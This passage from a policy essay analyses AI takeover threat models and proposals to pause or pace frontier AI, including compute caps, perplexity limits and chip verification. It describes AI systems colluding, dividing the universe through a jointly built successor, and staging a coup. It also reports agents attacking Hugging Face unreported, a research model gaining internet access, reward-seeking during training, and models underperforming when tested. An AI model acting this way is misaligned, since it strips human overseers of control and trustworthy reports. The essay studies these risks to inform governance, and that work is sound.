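Figures that cover more than these two data centres are similarly lopsided. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

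Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders despite this, so computing power has mattered less than one might expect. That could change once AI does most of the research, because more chips would then mean more researchers. If one side had 14 times as many chips and software 1.4 times as good, it could run about 20 times as many AI researchers. Its research would then go about six times as fast if λ in the growth model is 0.6. A growing American lead over China is therefore more plausible than a growing lead for one American company, whose closest rivals also have enormous data centres.

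### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might become dominant by growing faster than others, without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson of Forethought has considered whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world.

If two economies grow at the same rate, their shares of the total don't change. But if AI and robots can do nearly all the work, including research, a larger economy might grow faster because it can put more of them to work on further growth. Suppose a leading country produces 60% of the world's output and at first grows by 30% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 20%, and each side's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. The leader then produces 86% of the total after three years and 98% less than four months later.

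That last jump occurs because the formula grows towards infinity, but a real economy would run short of energy, land or materials. The leader's share can still become very large before then. The leader would be most likely to outgrow the rest if it kept its technology to itself and could get enough raw materials. Other countries could slow it down by copying its technology or refusing to sell to it. Even if the leader pulled ahead peacefully at first, they might also attack its factories while they still could.

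A country that outgrew the others could still be under human control. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats a takeover by AI and a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as separate dangers. For one AI system to end up in control this way, it would also have to take over the leading country.

### A deal to divide the universe

In the second version of Shapira's scenario, a small number of AI systems agree to split the universe. As with a deal between AI and people, all parties could gain by avoiding a war. The deal is much harder to keep going when the systems' relative strength is changing quickly.

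Suppose two AI systems each have a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything. Fighting today is worth 40% of the total to each, so both would prefer an even split. But one is improving faster, and in a year it will have a 90% chance of winning. It could then break the agreement and offer the other system slightly more than the 8% it could expect from fighting. If the other system expects this, it should attack now. The faster-improving system would like to promise not to use its future strength, but the other has no reason to trust that promise unless something enforces it.

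Advanced AI systems might be able to enforce such promises better than people can, because they could inspect each other. In a simple model from game theory, two programs must each choose whether to cooperate or cheat, and each can read the other's code first. Suppose both follow the rule "cooperate if the other program is an exact copy of me, and otherwise cheat". If either side changes its program to cheat, the two are no longer copies, so the other program cheats too. Neither side gains from the change, so they can cooperate even if they meet only once.

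Real systems would find this harder. Nobody can fully interpret a frontier model's weights, and a system could show one set of weights while running another. Building a successor together might be more robust. Both systems would check its design, and it would pursue both sides' goals, weighted as they had agreed. They could hand over their factories and computers in small steps, so that neither could gain much by cheating at any one step. Once the successor controlled everything, neither original system would be strong enough to break the agreement.

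This arrangement would also blur Shapira's distinction between one system and a few, because the deal would leave a single successor in control.

People would struggle to join such a deal. They can't let others inspect their minds, and a government can't reliably bind its successors. People might also be too slow to check a complicated agreement between much more capable systems. Most importantly, those systems wouldn't need people's consent if people had little chance of winning a fight. Kokotajlo describes a scenario in which powerful AI systems stage a coup and form "a new coalition in which AIs call the shots".

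People have bargaining power while AI still needs them to make chips and run power stations. But they face the same problem as the weaker system in the example, because an AI that accepts a generous deal now may be able to abandon it later. Their best chance may be for at least one powerful system to care what happens to them and bargain for them. They would then receive a share of the future, but would depend on that system to keep defending it.

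### Would different systems stick together?

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that many capable AI systems would not necessarily collude against people. Collusion requires communication and some common purpose, and developers can make both less likely. They can give systems different training and information, keep them from sharing memories, and reward one for finding faults in another's work. A plot among such systems would be fragile because any one of them could expose it.

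The strength of this argument depends on how different the systems are. Suppose 100 systems know about a plot, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that none of them reports it is 0.6% if they decide independently, but 95% if they are so alike that they all make the same choice. None of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident alerted the company. They all came from one developer, so they were a poor test of Drexler's proposal, but the result is a bad sign for any company that plans to have copies of a model police one another.

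Models from different companies may also be similar. Developers train them on much of the same text, and distillation makes one company's model behave more like another's. The leaks that stop one developer from getting too far ahead may also make it easier for several developers' systems to cooperate. However, nobody has shown that this similarity would lead models to join the same takeover attempt, and models that reason in similar ways can still have different goals.

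Copies of the same system can also work against each other. When a chess program plays itself, each side still tries to win, and two copies of a language model might argue hard for opposing parties in a lawsuit. Whether a million copies count as one system depends on the goals they pursue once their instructions no longer constrain them. If every copy's goal is for the world to contain as many mathematical proofs as possible, they have little reason to compete. But if each copy's goal is a high score for itself, their interests conflict even though they have the same character, and they may need to bargain as separate systems would.

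The number of AI companies can therefore be a misleading guide to how many systems would end up in control. If one model did most of the work in rival companies, armies and governments, and its copies shared a goal, the copies could together have a decisive strategic advantage even if no company or country had one.

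## What would a pause consist of?

Shapira's solution is a pause, but the word can mean anything from a six-month break in large training runs to a worldwide ban lasting decades. Proposals differ on what has to stop, who has to stop, for how long, and what would allow work to resume. Since the summer of 2026, AI companies have mostly talked about pacing instead, which means slowing progress so that safety work can keep up.

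### Six months, then a ban

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the labs and outside experts to spend that time writing shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't stop voluntarily. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

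No major lab stopped, and Musk launched a new AI company, xAI, the same year. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that called extinction risk from AI a global priority but didn't call for a halt. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the US government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

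Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to a pause for alignment research. It is a weaker objection to a pause for writing rules, because governments could have used the time to prepare for later models.

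In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement much shorter than its 2023 letter. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter had a minimum length, but this ban has no set dates. The second condition means the public could keep the ban in place even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. That would matter to anyone who expects people to lose control of the future even to well-behaved AI.

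The statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition has been met. It also sets no objective threshold for superintelligence, so a company training its next frontier model can always say that the model falls short of it.

### A treaty with numbers in it

A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft treaty for such a prohibition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, includes definitions, numerical limits and provisions for a governing council. The researchers call the numbers best guesses.

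The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability, so the treaty restricts the steps that might lead to it. Any AI development that breaks the limits without authorisation counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

The main limits are on training compute:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
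- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval, has to accept monitoring, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without permission.

A stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of finished models and to all training of models that predate the treaty. An existing frontier model starts out far more capable than a new one, so a developer could make it dangerous with much less computing.

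These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so both would have been illegal to train, though neither was the best model of its time. People could keep using existing models, since the aim is to stop AI from getting more capable while preserving its current abilities.

The treaty also bans clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips outside monitored facilities. Each H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Here is how long such a cluster would need to reach the training ban at full speed:

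10^24 / (16 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years

Real training runs often get only about half of a chip's top speed, so a small hidden cluster would need four years to break the main ban. At that speed, the same cluster would pass the 10^23 limit on further training in about five months and the 10^22 monitoring threshold in about two weeks. The cluster limit therefore makes the main ban very hard to break in secret, but protects the two lower thresholds much less. To stop people from wiring several small clusters together, the draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a site, have fast connections between machines, or work together on the same job.

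Limits on training compute aren't enough by themselves, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. After three years at that rate, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. Some advances arrive all at once. The transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years of progress at that rate.

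The treaty would therefore also restrict research, which its drafters admit is normally a bad idea. It would ban work that makes general AI more capable or undermines the monitoring, but allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The drafters think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned work.

More recent figures suggest that the research limits matter even more than the drafters expected. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and often far less. If one of them took 3 × 10^25, the treaty's ban is only 30 times lower, and algorithms improving threefold a year would close that gap in about three years.

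An executive council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Both would have to agree before the council took any new step, and either could veto a decision by the technical body that handles the details. Neither country could therefore loosen the limits alone, but either could keep them from being tightened, even though a fixed limit gets weaker as algorithms improve.

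Other countries would join, partly because only members would keep access to large numbers of AI chips. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last as long as alignment takes, potentially decades, and think five years might not be enough. Their suggested conditions for lifting it include an alignment field that has been solving problems for years, good controls on misuse, and a single AI project under worldwide monitoring. They accept that the world would lose useful technology in the meantime, and that a government could abuse the powers the treaty gives it.

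The treaty limits training and research, but one gap is that it doesn't cap how much people may use existing models. Scher and colleagues say this approach works only if the halt comes before anyone has trained AI that can substantially automate AI research. After that, governments would also need more invasive measures to control how people run the models. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that such AI may be close or may already exist.

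### Capping speed as well as size

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed limits on running AI several months before the treaty draft, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Under his proposal, no more than 10^27 FLOP in total could go into any model's output, and no AI system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. Developers would have to report anything above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second.

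The speed cap is meant to stop AI from thinking so fast that people can't follow or intervene. Aguirre roughly estimates that 10^18 FLOP per second takes about 1,000 H100s, so the cap would allow a single system about 100,000 of them, less than a tenth of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2. The cap's effect depends on what counts as one system. If ten thousand copies of a model work on a shared project, they should presumably count together, but a company would have an incentive to describe them as separate.

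The cap on total compute is a thousand times higher than the limit in the treaty draft. As of March 2025, no developer had trained a model with that much compute. The cap would still allow most of the 2026 Claude models, with more than a tenfold margin if McCandlish's figures cover the same computing as Aguirre's. Aguirre intended it as a backstop against runaway superintelligence and would let governments adjust it.

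For AI below the caps, Aguirre relies on liability and licences. He worries most about systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence, a combination close to goal-complete AI. If such a system caused harm, everyone responsible for building and operating it would be liable, even without proof that they had been careless. A company could avoid this liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that people could reliably control it. The most capable systems would need a licence before development began, and developers would have to give numerical guarantees of safety and control to get one.

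This is more targeted than a compute limit, since a chess engine and a general agent can take the same amount of computing to train. But it is much easier to dispute in court. Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and expects compute limits to get harder to maintain as chips and algorithms improve. He would keep superintelligence off limits until scientists understand it far better and the public has had a say.

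### From pausing to pacing

In July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments and companies to have the option to slow down, because each company and country is under strong pressure not to do so alone. They weren't asking anyone to slow down yet.

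The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, examined the request in August. It found "pacing" vague enough to cover many different policies, and proposed an if-then version. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff away from that research. The company could instead use them to bring existing AI to more users, or to make models and society safer.

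No company has to stop anything until it crosses a threshold, and IFP hasn't set the thresholds. Even then, paced automated research might improve AI much faster than today's research does. IFP considers that an advantage, because it wants to keep the medical and economic benefits and fears that a frightened public might otherwise demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres. But this version would do little for anyone who thinks today's pace is already too fast.

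In September, Amodei went further and said that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet by infecting huge numbers of computers. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if companies spend it on alignment.

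His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

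Anthropic has committed to the first step whatever others do. That step makes it easier to see whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but doesn't itself slow development. The second step would slow development, but Amodei says some forms of it are legally difficult and need government support. He says explicitly that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

One way to carry out the second step is to limit how many chips a company may use to make AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which work would count toward the limit. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI, since companies will relabel whatever they can. But they want companies to keep using their remaining chips for safety research and for customers, so they reject the simplest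 rule, which would count everything an AI company does.

Such a limit might slow progress less than its size suggests. Cotra combined labour and experiments using a square-root formula, in which halving the chips for experiments slows research by only about 29%. If AI does the labour and runs on the same restricted chips, both inputs halve, and so does the pace of research. The limit would therefore slow research more as companies automated more of it, provided that it covered the chips running the AI researchers as well as those used for experiments.

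OpenAI published its proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, asked the leading labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, writes that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

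Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because they do say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. But the proposal doesn't constrain anyone until somebody attaches a number to the limit.

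| Proposal | What stops | For how long | Who stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training above GPT-4's level | At least six months | All AI labs | Time, which labs were to use for shared safety rules |
| Statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No set length | Everyone | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and research towards superintelligence | Potentially decades | As many countries as possible, led by the US and China | A record of success in alignment, plus controls on misuse |
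| Aguirre | Models above 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP per second | No set length | Countries that host AI | Better science and a worldwide public decision |
| IFP | Some resources for the riskiest automated research | While the risk lasts | Companies past a threshold | Safer methods or a more resilient society |
| Amodei | Nothing outright, but capabilities grow more slowly | Perhaps a year or two gained | Companies in democracies, then other countries | Outside confirmation that models are safe enough |
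| OpenAI | Progress past each agreed limit | Until safeguards catch up | All frontier labs | Proof of sufficient safeguards |

### What should the limit measure?

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed on 22 November. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text one token at a time, and perplexity is a measure of how well it has learned to. If p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then:

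loss = the average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, the same as a random guess among four equally likely options.

Pachocki published the scores of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on text from the company's codebase that the models hadn't seen in training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. If labs set a limit 0.05 below the best model's loss, they would take more than two years to reach it at the old rate, but less than four months at the new one.

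Loss is a useful measure because it keeps falling as models improve, whereas models max out many other tests. It also reflects better algorithms, which a limit on training compute doesn't account for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers loss a much better measure than compute for this reason.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but on Anthropic's index of overall ability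 GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Mowshowitz points out that pretraining scores hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. If the pause proposed in the 2023 letter had taken effect, with "more powerful than GPT-4" measured by loss, OpenAI could have made most of its progress up to late 2025 without breaking it.

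Kaplan's second objection is that a lab could easily cheat by changing its training so that the loss looked worse but the model was no weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It would be bad at predicting ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

The third drawback is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. The growth of reward-seeking during o3's training also supports his concern. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another concern from Anthropic, that labs could use the delay to find better training methods and then catch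 up quickly.

Pachocki had already conceded some of this, acknowledging that loss misses advances outside pretraining, is hard to compare between labs, and doesn't correspond to any particular danger that a lab could test for. Some text is unpredictable however good the model is, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss, so it is hard to say how much a given improvement means. Ord suspects that the recent acceleration could be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration.

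Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to people's worries but harder to measure. METR spent eleven weeks estimating the speed-up at Anthropic alone, and its estimate still had a wide range. A fully trained model may also detect that it is being tested and underperform, though this is less of a concern with a model that has only been pretrained.

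Larsen and colleagues conclude that limiting perplexity would be good, but less good than other ways of pacing, and they would include it as one limit among several. That seems right, because a cap on one measure can stop models that a cap on another would let through. A cap of 140 on Anthropic's index would have stopped o1 and o3 but allowed GPT-4.5, while a suitable cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o1 and o3. A lab subject to both caps could not evade one just by shifting effort to the other kind of training.

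### What OpenAI actually stopped

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice. On 18 August 2026, the month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. The rest of its training could continue.

The second halt was broader. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

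Both times, OpenAI decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. In September, it halted after a specific containment fault and resumed within eleven days. Stopping to repair a fault is sensible, but it doesn't commit the company to building less. It also sets a much lower bar for resuming than the treaty draft, whose conditions concern whether anyone knows how to align such models at all.

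OpenAI says that the September halt came "at a real competitive cost". The halt can't have crippled the company, since by November it had an unreleased model with a lower loss than any it had released. In the spring, the four leading American developers were only about two months apart. An eleven-day halt would use up less than a fifth of such a gap, but a six-month halt would last three times as long as the gap. Altman and Brockman argue for shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind. No leading developer has yet stopped alone for long enough to test how far behind it would fall.

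## Could a pause be agreed and enforced?

A country or company that stops alone may lose its lead to a rival. A simple game theory model shows when two countries would keep to a shared pause.

### When stopping pays

Suppose each of two countries can either race to build superintelligence or pause. A country that races while the other pauses gains W if all goes well. With probability p, the AI escapes control and both countries lose D, including the one that paused. A shared pause is worth S to each. Racing alone then beats a shared pause if:

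W(1 − p) − Dp > S

or, rearranged:

p < (W − S) / (W + D)

If W is 10, D is 100 and S is 5, racing alone is worthwhile only if p is below 5/110, or about 4.5%. A government that puts the risk at 3% would be tempted to cheat on a pause, while one that puts it at 6% would have no reason to.

The game has two more outcomes. Suppose that if both countries race, each has an even chance of winning, and that a country that pauses while the other races gains nothing even if no disaster happens. One country's results are then:

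| What happens | If the risk is 2% | If the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 5 | 5 |
| It races and the other pauses | 7.8 | −1 |
| Both race | 2.9 | −5.5 |
| It pauses and the other races | −2 | −10 |

At a risk of 2%, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better whatever the other country does, so both race and get a payoff of 2.9, although each would have got 5 if both had paused. At 10%, racing is still better if the other country races, but pausing is better if it pauses. The remaining danger is that one country breaks a shared pause because it fears the other already has.

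So each country needs some confidence that the other has paused. With these figures, pausing is the better choice if the chance of that is above (1 − p)/(21p), which is about 90% if the risk p is 5%, 43% if it is 10%, and 19% if it is 20%. Checks on a pause can therefore be less reliable if governments believe AI is more dangerous.

Checks can make a pause hold even at a risk of 2%. A country that cheats undetected receives 7.8, but only 2.9 if the other country finds out in time and starts racing too. Cheating therefore leaves a country worse off than keeping to the pause once the chance of getting caught exceeds 57%.

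All these values are invented, and they are the same for both countries. In reality, a pause is worth less to a country that it would freeze in second place. If S is 2 for that country, it will be tempted to race alone unless it puts the risk above 7.3%. China would therefore be less willing than the United States to accept an agreement that preserved the American lead, unless it got something else in return.

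Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race with no option to pause in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has some level of skill and decides how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest team wins, and the more safety it gave up, the likelier a disaster. They found that adding teams can increase the danger, especially when speed depends more on cutting corners than on skill. The danger also rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities. Teams that know they are level can see that cutting a few corners might decide the race, while a team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to do so because it may well make no difference to who wins.

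This is not an argument against verifying a pause, because knowing whether a rival has stopped is different from knowing how capable it is. Ideally, inspectors would confirm that no banned training runs are under way and would not reveal how capable anyone's models are. By contrast, when OpenAI and Anthropic published their models' loss figures, they gave rivals the kind of information that increases the danger in this model of the race.

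### Finding the chips

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, relies on the fact that AI chips are expensive and specialised, and that frontier training takes thousands of them. It proposes finding the existing chips, tracking new ones, and then monitoring what all of them do.

Tracking new chips is the easiest part of enforcing a pause. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory that goes with them. Inspectors at a fairly small number of factories could record each chip as it left and follow it to its buyer. Huawei's chips are made in China, so tracking those would require the Chinese government's cooperation.

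Existing chips are harder to find, because companies have been selling them for years and smugglers have moved some. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, measurements of electricity use, tips from whistleblowers, and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites.

Electricity use reveals the largest sites. With cooling and other equipment, 100,000 H100s use roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as a small city. But the treaty's limits are far below the computing power used to train frontier models. At half their top speed, about 780 H100s could reach the main limit of 10^24 FLOP in a month. They would cost around $24 million and use about one megawatt, which would be normal for a factory. Satellite images also give only a rough idea of what is inside a building. For example, Epoch AI's high estimate for Huawei's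 site in Horinger was about four times its low estimate.

A small gap in the inventory could therefore matter a lot. If the world had ten million H100-equivalents and governments found 99% of them, 100,000 would still be missing. Anyone who brought those together could pass the main limit in about six hours. Gathering that many chips unnoticed would be very hard, though, and the more realistic danger is a few hundred chips in each of many places.

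### Finding out what they are doing

Inspectors must also know whether a monitored chip is training a new model or running an existing one for customers. In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on one model and constantly send each other updates, while a chip answering customers' questions mostly exchanges data with a few neighbours. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections between small groups of chips, which would cripple large training runs but leave most ordinary use unaffected.

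Reinforcement learning makes this less reliable. During this training, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks just like ordinary use, and only occasionally updates its weights. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so the difference that inspectors would look for is getting smaller.

Another method is to require operators to record every job and let inspectors rerun a random sample on computers they trust. If 1% of the recorded jobs were really banned training, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. It is hard to prove that the record is complete. Inspectors also have to check the jobs without taking a company's weights or its customers' data, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their plan.

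Chips could eventually do some of the reporting automatically. For example, a server in a known place can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A more advanced chip might sign a record of its own work, or block large training jobs that don't have a licence. Scher and colleagues want mechanisms like these because they would allow freer use of chips with fewer inspections. Until they exist, the treaty would give inspectors constant physical access.

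Both sides would also have to trust the monitoring hardware built into the chips. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any, but a treaty that depended on American-designed hardware would revive the suspicion. China would want to inspect the design or add its own devices.

RAND's *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed reviews of these methods. It describes six largely independent layers of checking: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues think the layers could eventually let countries verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but some of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against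 a determined attacker.

Governments could start monitoring a pause now with factory records, satellite images, power data, human inspectors and rewards for whistleblowers. Tamper-resistant chips are probably years away, because engineers have to design and test them, and the new chips then have to replace those already in use. Devices attached to existing hardware could come sooner. In August 2026, IFP was still recommending that the United States set up hardware testbeds, hold prize competitions and build a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor other countries' computing without their cooperation, which would be useful with or without a treaty.

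Today's methods are intrusive, but they might be good enough to support a pause between governments that take the risk seriously. In the game above, a country that puts the risk at 10% needs only 43% confidence in the other side. The methods are much less adequate for governments that put the risk close to 5%.

### Policing ideas

Better algorithms would let a developer do more with the same chips, so the draft treaty also restricts some research. That restriction is much harder to check, because a researcher can work out a new training method on a whiteboard.

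The researcher still needs chips to test the method, so limits on computing also slow research, especially on methods that work only at a large scale. But a method that shows its value in small experiments could be developed without being caught by any check on chips. Much research also has more than one use. A technique that makes models cheaper to run for hospitals also makes them cheaper to run as AI researchers, and somebody would have to decide whether to allow it.

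Scher and colleagues propose legal bans backed by several kinds of verification, and point to governments' experience of restricting research on nuclear and chemical weapons. The people working on a secret project are probably the best source of evidence that it exists. Suppose a project employs 200 researchers, and each has a 1% chance per year of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is 87%. With 20 researchers, the chance is 18%.

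If AI systems did most of the research, a secret project might need only a handful of loyal people, and the AI might not report anything. None of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face alerted the company. This is a strong reason to agree on research limits before AI can do most of the work, since afterwards there would be fewer people who could be questioned or might talk.

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it then, but that advances in AI could weaken it. Its limits on research are the part most vulnerable to such advances. A pause that didn't restrict research on algorithms would be much easier to verify, but would become less effective every year.

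### Why earlier bans held or failed

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow on each other's territory. The ban covered what each side could detect from a distance, and the two superpowers kept to it. The 1996 treaty that bans all nuclear tests has never come into force, because several countries that must ratify it haven't. Even so, its monitoring network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017.

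The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Making the material for a bomb takes large, unusual facilities, and the treaty offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up weapons, many of which also had a superpower's protection. But inspectors at first focused on the sites that governments declared, and before 1991 they missed a large secret programme in Iraq. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and then built a bomb.

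The Biological Weapons Convention is a much worse precedent. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and soon expanded its weapons programme, using a civilian organisation, Biopreparat, as cover. The convention had no inspectors. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and other governments couldn't prove otherwise. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments learned its true scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. So the whistleblower calculation above is too optimistic for a police state, where speaking out is dangerous and most workers know only their own part.

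Countries spent years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) takes this as a reason to start designing AI verification early. He also criticises Amodei's plan to begin with an alliance of democracies, because inspectors need access wherever the risks are, including in rivals' territory. The nuclear agreements worked as well as they did partly because they included rivals.

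We can learn little from human cloning about whether countries would pause a technology that could decide which of them dominates the world. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people. Nobody has confirmed a case since, even though there was no binding global treaty and there were no inspectors. But no country would gain much power from cloning people, so W in the game was tiny, and most of the public found the idea repellent.

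The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required companies to give up profitable chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every country eventually joined, and the treaty has ended about 99% of production of the chemicals it covers. A few companies made most of these chemicals and were developing substitutes. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members with the costs. In 2018, scientists found from air samples that someone was making one of the chemicals again, and they traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell soon afterwards.

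Computing looks more like nuclear material, because frontier training needs expensive equipment from a few suppliers. Algorithm research is closer to biology, where a small laboratory can do work with both peaceful and dangerous uses. Narrow AI could replace general AI, as safer chemicals replaced those banned by the ozone treaty, but only for uses that don't need a general system. Air sampling, which can detect emissions of the banned chemicals, would not reveal a hidden training run.

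### Where governments stand

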